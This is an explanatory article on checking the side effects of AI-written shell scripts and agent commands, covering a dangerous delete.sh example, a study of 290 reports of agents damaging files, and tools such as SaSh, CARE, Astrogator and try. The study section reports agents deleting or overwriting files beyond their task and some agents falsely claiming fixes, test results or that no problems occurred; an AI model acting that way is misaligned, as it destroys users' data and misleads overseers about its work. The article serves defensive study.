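# Reviewing the side effects of AI-generated code before accepting it

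## What a side effect is, and why reading the code does not reveal it

In programming, a side effect is any change a program makes outside its own memory and printed output. Examples include writing, deleting or renaming a file, or changing who may open it. Most side effects are the reason for running the program. JavaScript programmers, for instance, run `npm install` to add ready-made software to a project, and the command has to put files on the disk to do that. Problems come from unrequested changes, which are side effects that the user's request neither asked for nor implied.

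Files sit in folders, also called directories, which can sit in other folders. On Linux and macOS, they all sit under one top folder, the root, written `/`. The path `/home/ana/old/notes.txt` leads from the root through three folders to a file. Besides the file's contents, the system stores its name, its owner, its permissions (who may read it, change it or run it as a program), its timestamps and sometimes extended attributes, which are small labels that other programs attach. All of this is metadata, and a program can change it without changing the contents. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (2026), had ChatGPT write a two-line script that resets the timestamp on every file in a folder, and ran it on 10,000 files.

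A change list is a record of all the changes to files and metadata that a tool captured. A complete change list for that run has 10,000 entries. Hardly anyone will read one that long, so some tools also produce an effect summary, a shortened account for a person or an agent to review. One sentence is enough to summarize the timestamp script's effects, but a summary that short might leave out the only important change made by another script.

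People give a computer commands of this sort through a shell, a program that reads a typed line, runs the command in it and prints the result. The command `rm notes.txt` deletes notes.txt permanently, without moving it to the recycle bin. A script is a text file of commands that the shell runs from top to bottom. An AI model can write a script in seconds for a user who could not have written it and may not be able to read it.

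An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by issuing commands and reading their results. The model only produces text. A separate program, the harness, runs the commands on the user's computer and returns the output to the model. The harness also controls when to show an approval prompt, which displays a command and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which this loop repeats hundreds of times and the agent has the same file permissions as the user.

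Whether users get a script in a chat window or a command in an approval prompt, they can judge it only by the text of the code.

### A script that empties the wrong folder

Lamprou and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a language model for a script that cleans up the folder it sits in. The model returns a file, delete.sh, with one line in it:

```
rm -fr "$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"/*
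```

The line is easiest to read from the inside out. `$0` is the name the user ran the script by, which the shell passes to the script as parameter zero under The Open Group's standard. `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it from that name, which should leave the folder. `cd` moves into the folder, and `&& echo $PWD` prints its full path if the move worked. The shell puts whatever the part inside `$( )` printed back into the line, adds `/*`, which means everything in that folder, and passes the result to `rm -fr`, which deletes it all, including subfolders, without asking for confirmation.

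Suppose the script sits in Ana's folder `/home/ana/old`. The result depends on what she types and where she is when she types it.

| What Ana types | Her current folder | What `${0%/*}` yields | `cd` | What `rm` deletes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sh /home/ana/old/delete.sh` | any | `/home/ana/old` | works | the contents of `/home/ana/old` |
| `sh old/delete.sh` | `/home/ana` | `old` | works | the contents of `/home/ana/old` |
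| `./delete.sh` | `/home/ana/old` | `.` (the current folder) | works | the contents of `/home/ana/old` |
| `sh delete.sh` | `/home/ana/old` | `delete.sh` | fails | everything on the machine that Ana can write |

(Even in the good cases hidden files at the top of the folder survive, and the script deletes itself. These are quibbles.)

When Ana types `sh delete.sh`, the name contains no slash, so the shell has nothing to cut and the script treats `delete.sh` itself as the folder. `cd` fails because `delete.sh` is a file, `echo` never runs, and the shell inserts nothing into the line. An empty name followed by `/*` is just `/*`, which means everything in the root folder, so `rm` starts deleting there and works down through the subfolders. `sh delete.sh` is a natural command to type from inside the folder you want to clean.

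The line's apparent precaution, `&&`, means "only if that worked", but it applies only to printing the path, not to the deletion. A less careful author might have used a semicolon, which would make the shell print the path either way. `sh delete.sh` would then have emptied the right folder, because a failed `cd` leaves the shell where it was, in `/home/ana/old`.

Someone checking this line for danger will probably look for a dangerous path, but it doesn't contain one. To catch the fault, they would have to know that `$0` holds whatever the user typed, that the cutting rule leaves a name without a slash unchanged, that a failure inside `$( )` does not stop the rest of the line, and that an empty value followed by `/*` points to the root directory. They could look up all of that, but the script doesn't show where somebody will call it from. A trial run doesn't rule out the fault either, because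 Ana could run `./delete.sh` successfully and still not know what `sh delete.sh` would do.

Lamprou and colleagues print the prompts used to generate five other scripts with ChatGPT, but they give neither a prompt nor a model for delete.sh. The script is therefore a good example of the fault, but it provides no evidence of how often models produce it.

Human programmers made this kind of mistake before AI did. In January 2015, users of Steam, the games shop run by Valve, found that its Linux program had wiped their files. GamingOnLinux's *steam has a rather silly bug and it can remove your files* (2015) shows the line responsible, `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`, which ran with no check on the folder name and sat just below a programmer's comment that read "Scary!" When `STEAMROOT` was empty, the command applied to everything from the root down. CIO's *Scary Steam for Linux bug erases all the personal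 files* notes that `rm` can delete only what the user has permission to write, so users lost personal files but not the operating system. According to Hackaday's *How A Steam Bug Once Deleted All Of Someone’s User Data* (2024), the first user had moved his Steam folder to another drive and left a link in the old place, and he also lost the files on his backup drive because it was plugged in. A second user hit the bug by starting the script directly with debugging switched on. Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened* suggests, though it is only a personal blog post, that the cause may have been how the script handled its zeroth argument, `$0`, which is also where delete.sh goes wrong.

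Both delete.sh and the Steam script use expansion. Most programming languages evaluate the parts of a line, but the shell treats them as text and replaces any special codes with other text before it runs the command. `rm` therefore acts on expanded text that the reviewer does not see in the script. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) describes expansion as part of both the shell's power and its danger.

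*Caruca* (2025), a paper on working out what commands do, points out that a shell script changes files only through the commands it runs. So besides dealing with expansion, a reader who wants to know the script's effects needs to know exactly what each command does to the files it finds. That is feasible for `rm`. The line `python3 setup.py`, an example from Zhong and colleagues, shows only that a second program will run, not what is in it.

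Side effects also depend on the state of the disk, so a command can destroy files even when a reader would find no mistake in it. In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, Anthropic's agent Cowork copied a set of documents and then deleted the originals. This is a sound way to move ordinary files, but these were iCloud placeholders, zero-byte stand-ins for files that Apple keeps on its servers. The agent copied the placeholders and destroyed 110 legal documents. In another report, an agent removing working folders on Windows followed the junctions inside them (pointers from one folder to another) into the user's own profile and deleted that too.

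*Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* (Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues) attributes the difficulty to the combination of dynamic expansion, reliance on outside programs and outside state, and the way these interact. *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) observes that even very careful shell programmers discover devastating bugs only when they run the program. The problem is presumably worse for people reading a model's code for the first time, since they did not write it.

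### What 290 public reports record

Nobody knows how many files agents have damaged. The best evidence on what the damage looks like comes from Zhong and colleagues, who collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports include 205 GitHub issues (public pages where users report faults to a program's developers), 31 social media posts, 25 product forum posts, 18 blog posts and 11 entries in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Anthropic's Claude Code (97 reports), OpenAI's Codex (61), Cursor (37), Gemini (32) and Copilot (28).

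The researchers left out cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Where several reports described one event they kept the earliest, according to YoloFS's *The 290-report study of agent filesystem misuse*, a breakdown on the website of the file system that the same group built. They then sorted the rest by how much had actually happened:

- 158 incidents, with confirmed harm;
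- 49 exploits, in which someone demonstrated a working attack;
- 83 weaknesses, meaning flaws without any demonstrated impact.

The figures on harm are based on the 207 incidents and exploits. For each question, the researchers also excluded reports that did not contain an answer, so the percentages below have different denominators.

Overwriting was the most common harm, at 44%. Agents replaced source files with stubs, replaced real data with invented data, or cut files to zero bytes. Deletion made up 39%, and the remaining 17% were leaks of secrets such as passwords and access keys. This scheme has no separate category for changes to permissions or ownership.

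In 42% of the reports, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on: 15% involved system files, 14% the user's other files and 13% secrets. (An earlier version on the website gives 16% and 13% for the first two, so a difference of one percentage point means little.) Restricting the agent to the project folder is not a simple fix, because agents often have good reason to work outside it. For instance, programs read settings from the user's home folder, and installers write to shared folders.

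After causing harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports that recorded a reaction. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised. In the other 11% it gave a false account, claiming bug fixes it had not made or inventing test results or recovery steps. The study calls this lying, which a public bug report cannot establish about a model, but a user who relied on the agent's closing message would have been misled. One agent said that no problems had occurred right after it had erased a file.

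Most users (83%) noticed the harm immediately, while 10% found out later and 8% never realised (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding). Late discoveries included deleted code, which can be hard to spot when its removal also makes an error message go away. Among the reports with a known outcome, 23% describe total loss of the data and 17% partial loss, so nobody could fully undo the harm in 40% of cases. Another 29% took the user real effort to repair, for example from backups, and only 31% were easy to repair.

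Several of the cases repeat the delete.sh problem. One agent wanted to delete a file named `~`, but the shell reads an unquoted tilde as the user's home folder, so the agent deleted the home folder. Another meant to clear out a build folder with `rm -rf *`, which deletes everything in the current folder. The user had interrupted the session shortly before, which left the shell in the project's main folder, and the command ran there instead. A third ran the setup commands for a web project in the wrong folder and wiped out a user's development directory. The researchers count the model as a cause in 168 of the 290 reports. In 27 of those, it understood the task but used the tool incorrectly, for example by quoting badly. They assign the rest of the blame to harnesses and users, in part because approval prompts show commands without their effects.

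These numbers seem solid as a catalogue of what goes wrong, but they are close to useless as rates, and the 83% is the figure most likely to mislead. People report harm that they have noticed. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that agents make 1,000 harmful changes, and users notice 200 at once, 25 later and the other 775 never. If every noticed case led to a report, 89% of the reports (200 out of 225) would describe harm that the user noticed at once, while the true share would be 20%. The 8% who never realised are in the collection only because security researchers reported the cases for them, and those were typically silent thefts of passwords and keys. Nobody reports an altered setting or a loosened permission that nobody ever looked at. So the study cannot show how good people are at noticing unrequested changes, and it doesn't claim to.

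Selection affects the other figures too. People are more likely to report spectacular losses than small ones, which probably raises the share of permanent damage. Claude Code's 97 reports may reflect how many people use it and where they complain. Many of the reports each rely on one user's recollection, and in one case where an agent deleted all the files its user owned, the logs did not include the exact command.

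The labelling also deserves some caution. The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand to develop their categories. An agent then labelled all 290, so they could compare its labels with their own on the first 100 and use them as a first draft for the other 190. They reviewed its output by hand and refined the definitions as they went. That is a reasonable procedure, but they don't report how often the agent agreed with them, and a reviewer who starts from a machine's draft may accept a doubtful label. I expect this matters little for "deleted a drive" and more for "apologised" or "noticed later".

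### Before the run, after a staged run, after the real one

If a script's text is a poor guide to its side effects, a reviewer needs a description of the effects themselves and can get one at three points.

The earliest time to check for side effects is before the script runs. A person or an analysis program can try to work out from the code what it will do, or the user can ask for a dry run, in which a command reports what it would do without doing it. Nothing is at risk yet, but someone has to foresee problems such as `cd` failing, and many commands have no dry run. Lamprou and colleagues mention `find`, which can delete every file whose name matches a pattern and has no built-in dry run.

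The next chance to catch the fault comes after a staged run, which holds a program's changes in a separate place and leaves the real files as they were. The user can then commit the changes, which applies them to the real files, or discard them. The tool `try` works this way. When Lamprou and colleagues put `try` in front of `sh delete.sh`, the change list opens with `/home (deleted)`, and `try` asks whether to apply the changes. A user who has never heard of `$0` can understand that line. However, the list covers only the run that produced it. Had the user staged `./delete.sh` instead, the list would have contained only the right folder, and the fault would remain for the next person who types `sh delete.sh`.

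The last point is after the real run, when a tool compares the files with an earlier copy or reads back a log of what the program did. By then it is too late to prevent damage, but the record can reveal unnoticed damage while a backup still exists and show the user what to restore. For this to work, the record must be somewhere the script could not write. Running `sh delete.sh`, for example, would delete a log in Ana's home folder along with everything else.

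## Predicting a script's effects without running it

If Ana could find out before running `sh delete.sh` what it would delete, she wouldn't need a staged run or a backup. For some commands this is easy. For example, `git clean` deletes files that the version-control program Git isn't tracking, and `git clean -n` lists those files without deleting them.

### Dry runs

A command has a dry run only if its programmers wrote one, and there is no standard option for requesting it. Lamprou and colleagues list `--dry-run`, `--fake`, `--no-commit`, `--print`, `--just-print`, `--simulate`, `-n` and `-s`. Guessing the option is risky because `cp -n`, for example, actually copies files, skipping only those that already exist at the destination. Neither `find` nor `rm` has a dry run.

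A dry run follows a separate path through the program that works out what the program would do without doing it. Its report is accurate only if the programmers kept this path consistent with the normal one. Lamprou and colleagues checked this for five commands: `git clean`, `patch` (which applies a list of edits to files), `rename`, `rsync` (which copies files between folders or machines) and `stow` (which manages links to installed software). They ran each task once with the command's own dry run and once as a staged run under `try`, then discarded the staged changes.

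For `git clean`, `patch` and `stow`, the dry run and `try` listed the same effects. `rename` differed only in form, since its dry run printed `a -> b` while `try` reported that `a` was gone and `b` was new, so the reader has to work out that no data was lost. With logging to a file turned on, `rsync`'s dry run left out effects in the log file that `try` captured. An incomplete log does little harm, but similar gaps can be expected when a dry run uses a separate code path, which may cover the command's main job and miss an option's side effects. Five established commands are a small and probably favourable sample.

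The dry runs took 0.03 seconds on average, compared with 0.26 for `try`. A user wouldn't notice that difference, but it matters more for a long job, because `try` has to run the whole job before it can report anything.

A more serious limitation is that a dry run covers one command, while a script usually contains several. Suppose a script renames `report.txt` to `report-old.txt` and then uses `rsync` to copy the folder to a backup drive. If you dry-run both commands, `rename` prints the new name but changes nothing, so `rsync` still finds `report.txt` and lists it as a file to copy. That preview matches the current disk, but the real script would copy `report-old.txt` instead.

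### Running a script on unknown values

Symbolic execution can analyze a whole script. An analysis program works through the code much as the shell would, but replaces each value that depends on the user or the machine with a symbol that stands for any possible value. When the script branches, the program follows both paths and records the conditions for taking each one. It then uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, to check whether any possible path leads to something forbidden.

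Lazarek and colleagues built a tool called SaSh that does this for shell scripts, and they demonstrate it on the Steam script that wiped users' files. The line that sets the folder name contains the same expression as delete.sh, which bears out the blogger's guess about `$0`:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
# ... 342 more lines ...
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

SaSh treats `$0` as unknown, so the folder that `cd` tries to enter is unknown too. The analysis therefore splits into two cases at the `&&`.

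| Part of the script | If `cd` works | If `cd` fails |
|---|---|---|
| `echo $PWD` | prints the folder's path | never runs |
| `STEAMROOT` | holds that path | is empty |
| `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*` | deletes the folder's contents | deletes `/*` |

When the analysis reaches `rm`, SaSh looks up a description of the command, which says that `rm` deletes every path in its arguments. SaSh also has a rule that a script must not delete critical paths such as `/` and `/home`. The solver finds that `cd` could fail and that the script would then break this rule, so SaSh warns that line 359 may delete `/*` because `$STEAMROOT` is empty. The analysis took 4.8 seconds on the full 450-line script. When the researchers added a check that `STEAMROOT` is not empty, the warning disappeared.

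SaSh's unknown value already covers the case where someone types the script's name without a slash, which a human reader would have had to think of.

Following every route through the Steam script would take far too long, since there are 83 branching points between the two lines and almost any command can fail. Even `rm a b c` could fail on any combination of the three files. SaSh therefore treats each command as either succeeding or failing as a whole, and it explores a failure only where the script branches on the result, for example with `if` or `&&`. It follows most loops three times by default. Before the full analysis, it makes a quick pass that takes the branch with more potentially destructive commands at each branching point.

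These shortcuts can make SaSh miss bugs. It finds the Steam bug because the line contains `&&`, an explicit branch. A script with `cd build` on one line and `rm -rf *` on the next has no explicit branch, so by its own rules SaSh would assume `cd` succeeded and would not explore what `rm` deletes when there is no build folder.

Lazarek and colleagues tested SaSh on 61 real scripts with 116 documented bugs. It found 115 of them, 97 within one second. ShellCheck, a widely used checker that looks for suspicious patterns in a script's text, gave a relevant warning for 42. The researchers then rewrote the scripts containing those 42 bugs without changing what they did, in one case by moving a slash from one line to another. SaSh still found all 42 bugs, while ShellCheck found none.

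The score of 115 out of 116 overstates how well SaSh works, though, because the researchers chose the eight kinds of misbehaviour it looks for by reviewing their own test scripts. Better evidence comes from 44 open-source projects, including PyTorch and Kubernetes, where SaSh found 70 previously unreported bugs. The researchers checked each one by hand, and the projects had accepted 27 of their fixes by the time of writing.

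Their claim of "no false positives" also means only that when they ran SaSh on the repaired version of each script, it never warned about the repaired bug. This shows that SaSh can tell these bugs from their fixes, but not how many needless warnings a user would get on a new script. The researchers had 119 correct scripts that could have helped answer this, but they used them to measure speed (SaSh finished 110 within a minute).

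A bigger problem for someone who wants to know all of a script's effects is how much SaSh leaves out. It does not analyze the code of `rm` or any other external program, so experts have to describe each command by hand. Each description covers what should be true before the command runs, what is true if it works, and what is true if it fails. For `rm`, the path is gone if the command works, and SaSh records no change if it fails. The library of descriptions is small, and a command that isn't in it gets an empty description, so SaSh treats `python3 setup.py` as changing nothing.

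SaSh's model of the disk is just as sparse. It records only whether each path is a file, a folder or deleted, and whether the script has read it. It leaves out permissions and file contents, so a script could make every private file readable by everyone without breaking any of SaSh's rules about files. SaSh also prints warnings rather than a list of changes, and the absence of a warning means only that it found none of the eight kinds of misbehaviour it checks for.

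*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes that symbolic execution could also help choose test files for a script. It describes a shell that would accept requests in plain English. A language model would answer with a script instead of operating the computer directly, because other programs can analyse a script and the user can run it again. One example script deletes every file in a folder except those open in the text editor Vim, which marks each open file with a hidden companion file ending in `.swp`. From the script's `if` lines, a solver could work out that a good test needs a folder containing files with and without these companions. NaSh would then run the script on such files in a throwaway environment.

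NaSh, a proposed but untested system, would use predictions only to choose what to test and would observe the effects in real runs, so a mistake in the model would matter less. It would still need descriptions of outside commands to choose good tests, and it would use random inputs for commands without a description. It would also summarize the effects of each run and keep old versions of changed files so that users could undo the run.

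### Judging a command from its text

A check that takes several seconds would slow an agent down at every command. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that takes 2.32 milliseconds on average. It first undoes common disguises, such as encoded text or a command wrapped inside another shell. It then scores the command's structure, the type of action, the paths involved and any match with 139 known dangerous patterns.

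The path score distinguishes reading from writing. `cat /etc/os-release` scores low because it only prints a system file. `echo X >> /etc/profile` scores high because it adds a line to the settings the shell loads at login. CARE combines the four scores into a weighted total. It allows commands with a low total and blocks those with a high one. If the total falls in between, CARE blocks the command when any single kind of evidence is strong enough, and otherwise leaves the decision to a language model.

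In a test on 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands, CARE blocked 167 of the dangerous ones (76%) and three of the safe ones (0.9%). A language model without the scores blocked 67% of the dangerous commands and 11% of the safe ones. Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM, blocked 82% of the dangerous commands and 46% of the safe ones. Wrongly blocked commands add up over a session. When an agent had up to five turns to complete a harmless task, it succeeded 65% of the time with either CARE or no checker, but only 49% of the time with Granite Guardian.

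CARE's results vary with the source of the dangerous commands. Its F1 score, out of 100, combines the share of dangerous commands it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. CARE scored 86 on the main test and 89 on a set of disguised commands, but only 69 and 66 on two collections of published exploits. A plain list of 22 forbidden patterns scored 82 on the second collection.

Almost all the dangerous commands in the main test come from collections of attack techniques, so the 76% is not an estimate of how many honest mistakes CARE would catch. Attacks often contain something conspicuous, such as a connection to a stranger's server, whereas an agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake uses the same `rm` command it would use to delete the right one.

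CARE returns a verdict and the evidence for it, but no list of effects. It also has no access to the user's request. Liu and colleagues count `find /tmp -name "*.tmp" | xargs rm`, which deletes temporary files, as a safe command. That is reasonable if the user wanted the files deleted. If the user had only asked how much space they took up, deleting them would be an unrequested change, but CARE would receive the same text in both cases.

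### Checking code against the request

Recognizing the one bug that SaSh missed also required knowing what the user wanted. The bug was in debootstrap, a script that installs a basic Debian Linux system into a folder. With the option `--print-debs`, the script printed a list of the software it needed, as intended, but then deleted the folder that the user had named. Scripts often should delete a folder that the user names, so a general rule against it would produce many false alarms.

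A checker could avoid this by comparing the script with the request, but requests are often vague. Gyawali and colleagues give the example "Delete all log files in the /logs directory," which doesn't specify whether to include subfolders, what counts as a log file, or how to handle a hidden file such as `.system.log`.

In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) propose that the user first confirm a precise version of the request. They work with Ansible, a system for configuring remote machines. They asked six language models for an Ansible program to copy a file from one path to another, meaning two paths on the remote machine. All six instead wrote code that copied the file from the controlling computer to the remote one.

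Their system, Astrogator, has a query language that reads much like English but is unambiguous about such points. One query is `move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`. The researchers expect that a language model could translate requests into this language, but they did not build the translator, and the user would have to check the translation.

Astrogator then converts both the query and the generated program into a common notation for changes to a machine's state, such as which files exist and who owns them. It works through both symbolically and compares the results. On 21 programming tasks, it verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. Ansible suits this method because it is a specialised language with a limited range of actions, and the researchers doubt it would work for every language.

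They also define the problem of unrequested changes more precisely than the other work. Let *U* be the set of programs that the user would accept, and let ⟦*s*⟧ be the set of programs that satisfy the query *s*. A program *p* is correct if *p* ∈ *U*, but no tool can test this, because only the user knows what belongs in *U*. Astrogator tests whether *p* ∈ ⟦*s*⟧ instead. If the query is good, ⟦*s*⟧ contains all of *U*, but it also contains other programs, because the query leaves details open. A program with an unrequested change can therefore satisfy the query even if the user would reject it.

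The researchers designed Astrogator to allow actions that the query doesn't mention. When the task is to copy a project with Git, for example, some generated scripts install Git first and others require it to be installed already. Users may not have the technical knowledge to specify every such detail in the query. Astrogator can also work out *p* ∖ *s*, a description of the choices in the script that the query didn't specify. These might include an extra program that the script installs, an owner that it sets for a file, or a user account that must already exist.

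This is close to what a reviewer needs, because the list no longer includes the changes the user asked for. But the list still mixes steps the request implies, such as installing Git, with steps it doesn't imply, and only the user can tell which are which.

The evaluation did not test this last step. Councilman and colleagues had Astrogator accept any program that satisfied the query, whatever else it did, so neither the 83% nor the 92% measures how well users would catch unrequested additions. The generated code did contain such additions. For a task that asked only to lock a user's password, one program edited the system's password file directly and also changed when the user would have to reset the password.

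### When the effect is not in the model

A tool can predict a command's effects only from the information it has about the command and the machine. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a project. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. The project's Makefile, a text file that `make` reads, defines what `clean` does. In one project, `clean` deletes only the build folder, but in another it deletes the source code and the project's history. A checker that reads only the command must give the same verdict in both projects. A general description of `make`, like those SaSh uses, would not help, because the difference is in the Makefile.

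Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command runs a tool that also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. When CARE checked the commands, 69.6% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without a checker.

A predictor can do better if it also reads the files the command refers to. To test this, the researchers paired each dangerous task with a safe one that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. They then had a language model allow or block each command, and varied the information it was given.

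| Information available to the model | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins with the needed command blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects observed in a trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The same language model made the predictions, using the command and the files it referred to. They prevented about as much harm as observation did, since the gap between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks and each task ran only once. But the model still blocked the needed command in 63 of the 102 safe twins, the same number as without predictions. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty that remains when a tool is only predicted to do no harm.

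The experiment did not include SaSh, and analysing the code might give firmer predictions than a language model does. However, some of the tools were compiled programs, which contain no shell code to analyse. SaSh would record no effects for either the dangerous or the safe version of such a tool unless someone had already written a description of it.

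## Running the script on a layered view of the files

A staged run needs no description of a compiled tool, because it runs the tool and records what changed. The difficulty is letting a program work on the real files without altering them. A script like delete.sh can reach any folder on the machine, so copying the files first would mean copying the whole disk. `try` avoids most of that copying. Lamprou and colleagues presented it in July 2026 at OSDI, a conference on operating systems, where it won a best-paper award.

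`try` runs a program in a "semisolate", so called because it isolates the program only partly. A container, the more common way to isolate a program, starts with its own set of files, so a script for tidying Ana's folder would not find that folder unless someone had copied it in or connected it. Under `try`, the script finds Ana's files in their usual places and can change or delete them, but the changes go somewhere else.

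### Two layers that look like one disk

`try` relies on OverlayFS, a part of Linux that presents two folders as one. One folder, the lower layer, holds the real files, and the other, the upper layer, starts out empty. When a program opens a file, OverlayFS looks in the upper layer first and then in the lower one. Anything the program writes goes into the upper layer. The program sees only the merged view of the two layers.

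Suppose Ana has a folder, `/home/ana/club`, with the files settings.txt, draft.txt and names.txt, and a script called tidy.sh:

```
echo "colour=blue" >> settings.txt
rm draft.txt
sort names.txt > sorted.txt
```

The script adds a line to one file, deletes another, and writes a sorted copy of the third to a new file. Ana types `try sh tidy.sh`.

Before the script starts, `try` creates a temporary folder for the upper layer, then sets up a separate overlay for each top-level folder, such as `/home` and `/etc`. A single overlay for `/` would not work, because OverlayFS does not accept a lower layer that contains the upper one.

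Setting up an overlay normally requires administrator rights. `try` avoids this requirement by using namespaces, a Linux feature that gives a group of running programs its own version of some part of the system. In its own user namespace, the script appears to run as the administrator but has no administrator rights over the real machine. In its own process namespace, it sees only the programs it started. `try` also makes the merged view the script's root folder, so even a full path like `/home/ana/club/draft.txt` leads to the merged view, not the real file.

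When the first line of tidy.sh opens settings.txt for writing, OverlayFS copies the file from the lower layer to the upper one, with its owner, permissions and timestamps, and the script writes to the copy. Brown calls this step copy-up in *Overlay Filesystem*, the Linux documentation for this feature. By default it copies the whole file, so adding one line to a 1 GB log, or only changing its permissions, takes up another gigabyte.

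The second line deletes draft.txt. OverlayFS must not change the lower layer, so it puts a marker called a whiteout in the upper layer under the same name. Any program that looks for draft.txt in the merged view now won't find it. If a script deletes a folder and creates a new one with the same name, OverlayFS marks the new folder as opaque, which hides the old contents.

The third line reads names.txt from the lower layer and creates sorted.txt in the upper one. When the script ends, the real folder is unchanged.

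| File | Real folder | Upper layer | Merged view | Change list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| settings.txt | old version | new version | new version | modified |
| draft.txt | present | deletion marker | absent | deleted |
| sorted.txt | absent | new file | new file | added |
| names.txt | present | nothing | the real file | no entry |

`try` produces the change list by comparing each entry in the upper layer with the real files. The comparison is simple in the source code of PaSh's *try* (2023), an earlier release (version 0.2.0). If the entry is a marker, `try` lists the file as deleted. If the entry is a file, `try` lists it as modified when the real disk has something at the same path and as added when it doesn't.

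These rules never compare file contents. Brown points out that OverlayFS copies a file up as soon as a program opens it for writing, even if the program writes nothing. Version 0.2.0 would list such a file as modified. It also skips any folder that exists in both layers, so a script could change a folder's permissions without producing an entry. The danger is limited because the same comparison decides what to commit, so the new permissions would never reach the real folder.

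The list has no entry for names.txt, which the script only read. To learn about reads, a user can turn on tracing, which logs the script's requests to the operating system in the order they occur. To save time, `try` records when a program opens, creates or deletes something by its path and ignores the individual reads and writes that follow. It also records failed attempts to open a file, since a program may behave differently when a settings file is missing.

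### Applying all, some or none

After showing the list, `try` prompts Ana to confirm the changes. If she does, it works through the upper layer from the outer folders inwards. It replaces the real settings.txt with the new version, deletes the real draft.txt because the upper layer contains a marker for it, and moves sorted.txt into place. If she just presses Enter, it applies nothing. Version 0.2.0 then keeps the upper layer on disk and prints its location, so she can inspect the files or commit them later.

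She can also accept the changes to settings.txt and sorted.txt and refuse the deletion, either by reviewing each change or by giving patterns for the paths to include or exclude. Lamprou et al. mention a colleague who staged a machine-learning job and kept only the best of the model versions it saved. Other users discarded all the changes when a program wrote outside the folder they expected, or when `chmod +x *` made every file in a folder executable. These are anecdotes, mostly from colleagues and students, but they show people catching unrequested changes from a list of paths.

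All the commands in a script share one merged view, which solves the problem that dry runs had with the renamed report. By the time `rsync` starts, `rename` has changed the name in that view, so `rsync` finds `report-old.txt`. `try` can also stack layers, so a second staged run starts from the uncommitted results of the first.

### What delete.sh looks like under `try`

Nothing stops `rm` when Ana types `try sh delete.sh`. It deletes its way through the merged view as it would through the real disk. Lamprou and colleagues print the beginning of the resulting list:

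```
/home (deleted)
/etc (deleted)
...
Apply these changes? [y/i/N]
```

A deleted folder takes up one line no matter how many files it contained, so the worst possible result of this script is also a short list. If Ana had typed `try sh old/delete.sh` from her home folder, every line would have begun with `/home/ana/old/`, so she can tell the two results apart without reading any code.

The `/etc` line is odd, though, because that folder holds the system's settings and an ordinary user can't delete it. The printed list may be simplified, or it may come from a user with more permissions than Ana. In version 0.2.0, at least, `try` commits with the user's ordinary permissions after the staged run ends, so `/etc` would not be deleted even if Ana typed `y`.

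If she presses Enter instead, she loses only a little time, but she can't tell from the list that the fault is in `$0`.

### Tests on five ChatGPT scripts

`try` is useful only if a staged run does what a normal run would do. Lamprou and colleagues tested this on the five scripts they had ChatGPT write.

| Script | What it does | What it changes | Slowdown under `try` |
|---|---|---|---|
| crawl | resets the timestamps of 10,000 files | 10,000 timestamps | 1.4× |
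| fresh | compresses 10,000 files of 10 KB each | replaces each file with a compressed one | 1.8× |
| archive | finds `.txt` files in 100 folders of 10,000 files each | nothing | 1.3× |
| logs | extracts error lines from a log of 10 million lines | creates one file | 1.9× |
| order | sorts a file of 10 million lines | creates one file | 1.1× |

They ran each script once with the changes discarded, to check that `try` had held back every change that a normal run makes. They also ran it once with the changes committed, to check that its output and the files on disk matched those from a normal run. They checked by hand and by comparing checksums (short codes computed from the data) across the whole disk. All five scripts passed both checks.

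The evidence is weaker for crawl than for the other scripts because crawl changes only a timestamp, which doesn't affect a checksum of a file's contents. Lamprou and colleagues do not say whether their checksums covered metadata. The best test of the five is probably fresh, since it makes `try` handle 10,000 deletions and 10,000 new files. None of the scripts does anything its user didn't ask for, so the results show that `try` doesn't change what correct scripts do, but they are little evidence of how well a user would spot a bad one.

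The researchers attribute the larger slowdowns to copying many files up, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the slowest script, logs, writes only one file. A likelier cause there is the fixed time needed to create and remove the merged view. In a separate test, running a program that creates no files took 165 milliseconds under `try`, most of it spent setting up and taking down the view. If searching the log takes only a fraction of a second, that time alone could account for the 1.9-fold slowdown. Scripts that create many files also take longer to exit. Writing 10,000 tiny files took 11 seconds, including 6.3 seconds to leave the namespaces.

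This overhead matters little for a script that someone runs now and then. But an agent that issues 300 commands and stages each one separately would spend about 50 seconds on the fixed overhead. Some students avoided this by running their agent's whole session under `try` and reviewing all its changes at the end.

`try` was between 1.3 and 226 times faster than Docker, a widely used container system. The largest figure, for archive, overstates the advantage because Docker had to copy all the input files into the container and the results back out, while archive only prints the names of the files it finds. Docker can avoid the copying by working directly on a real folder, but then it doesn't hold the changes back.

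### Committing the results or running the script again

After Ana approves a list of changes, `try` applies the files that the staged run already produced. Other tools discard the preview and run the command again. For example, *firstrun*, a small open-source tool, ends its preview with a menu whose first option is "Run it for real".

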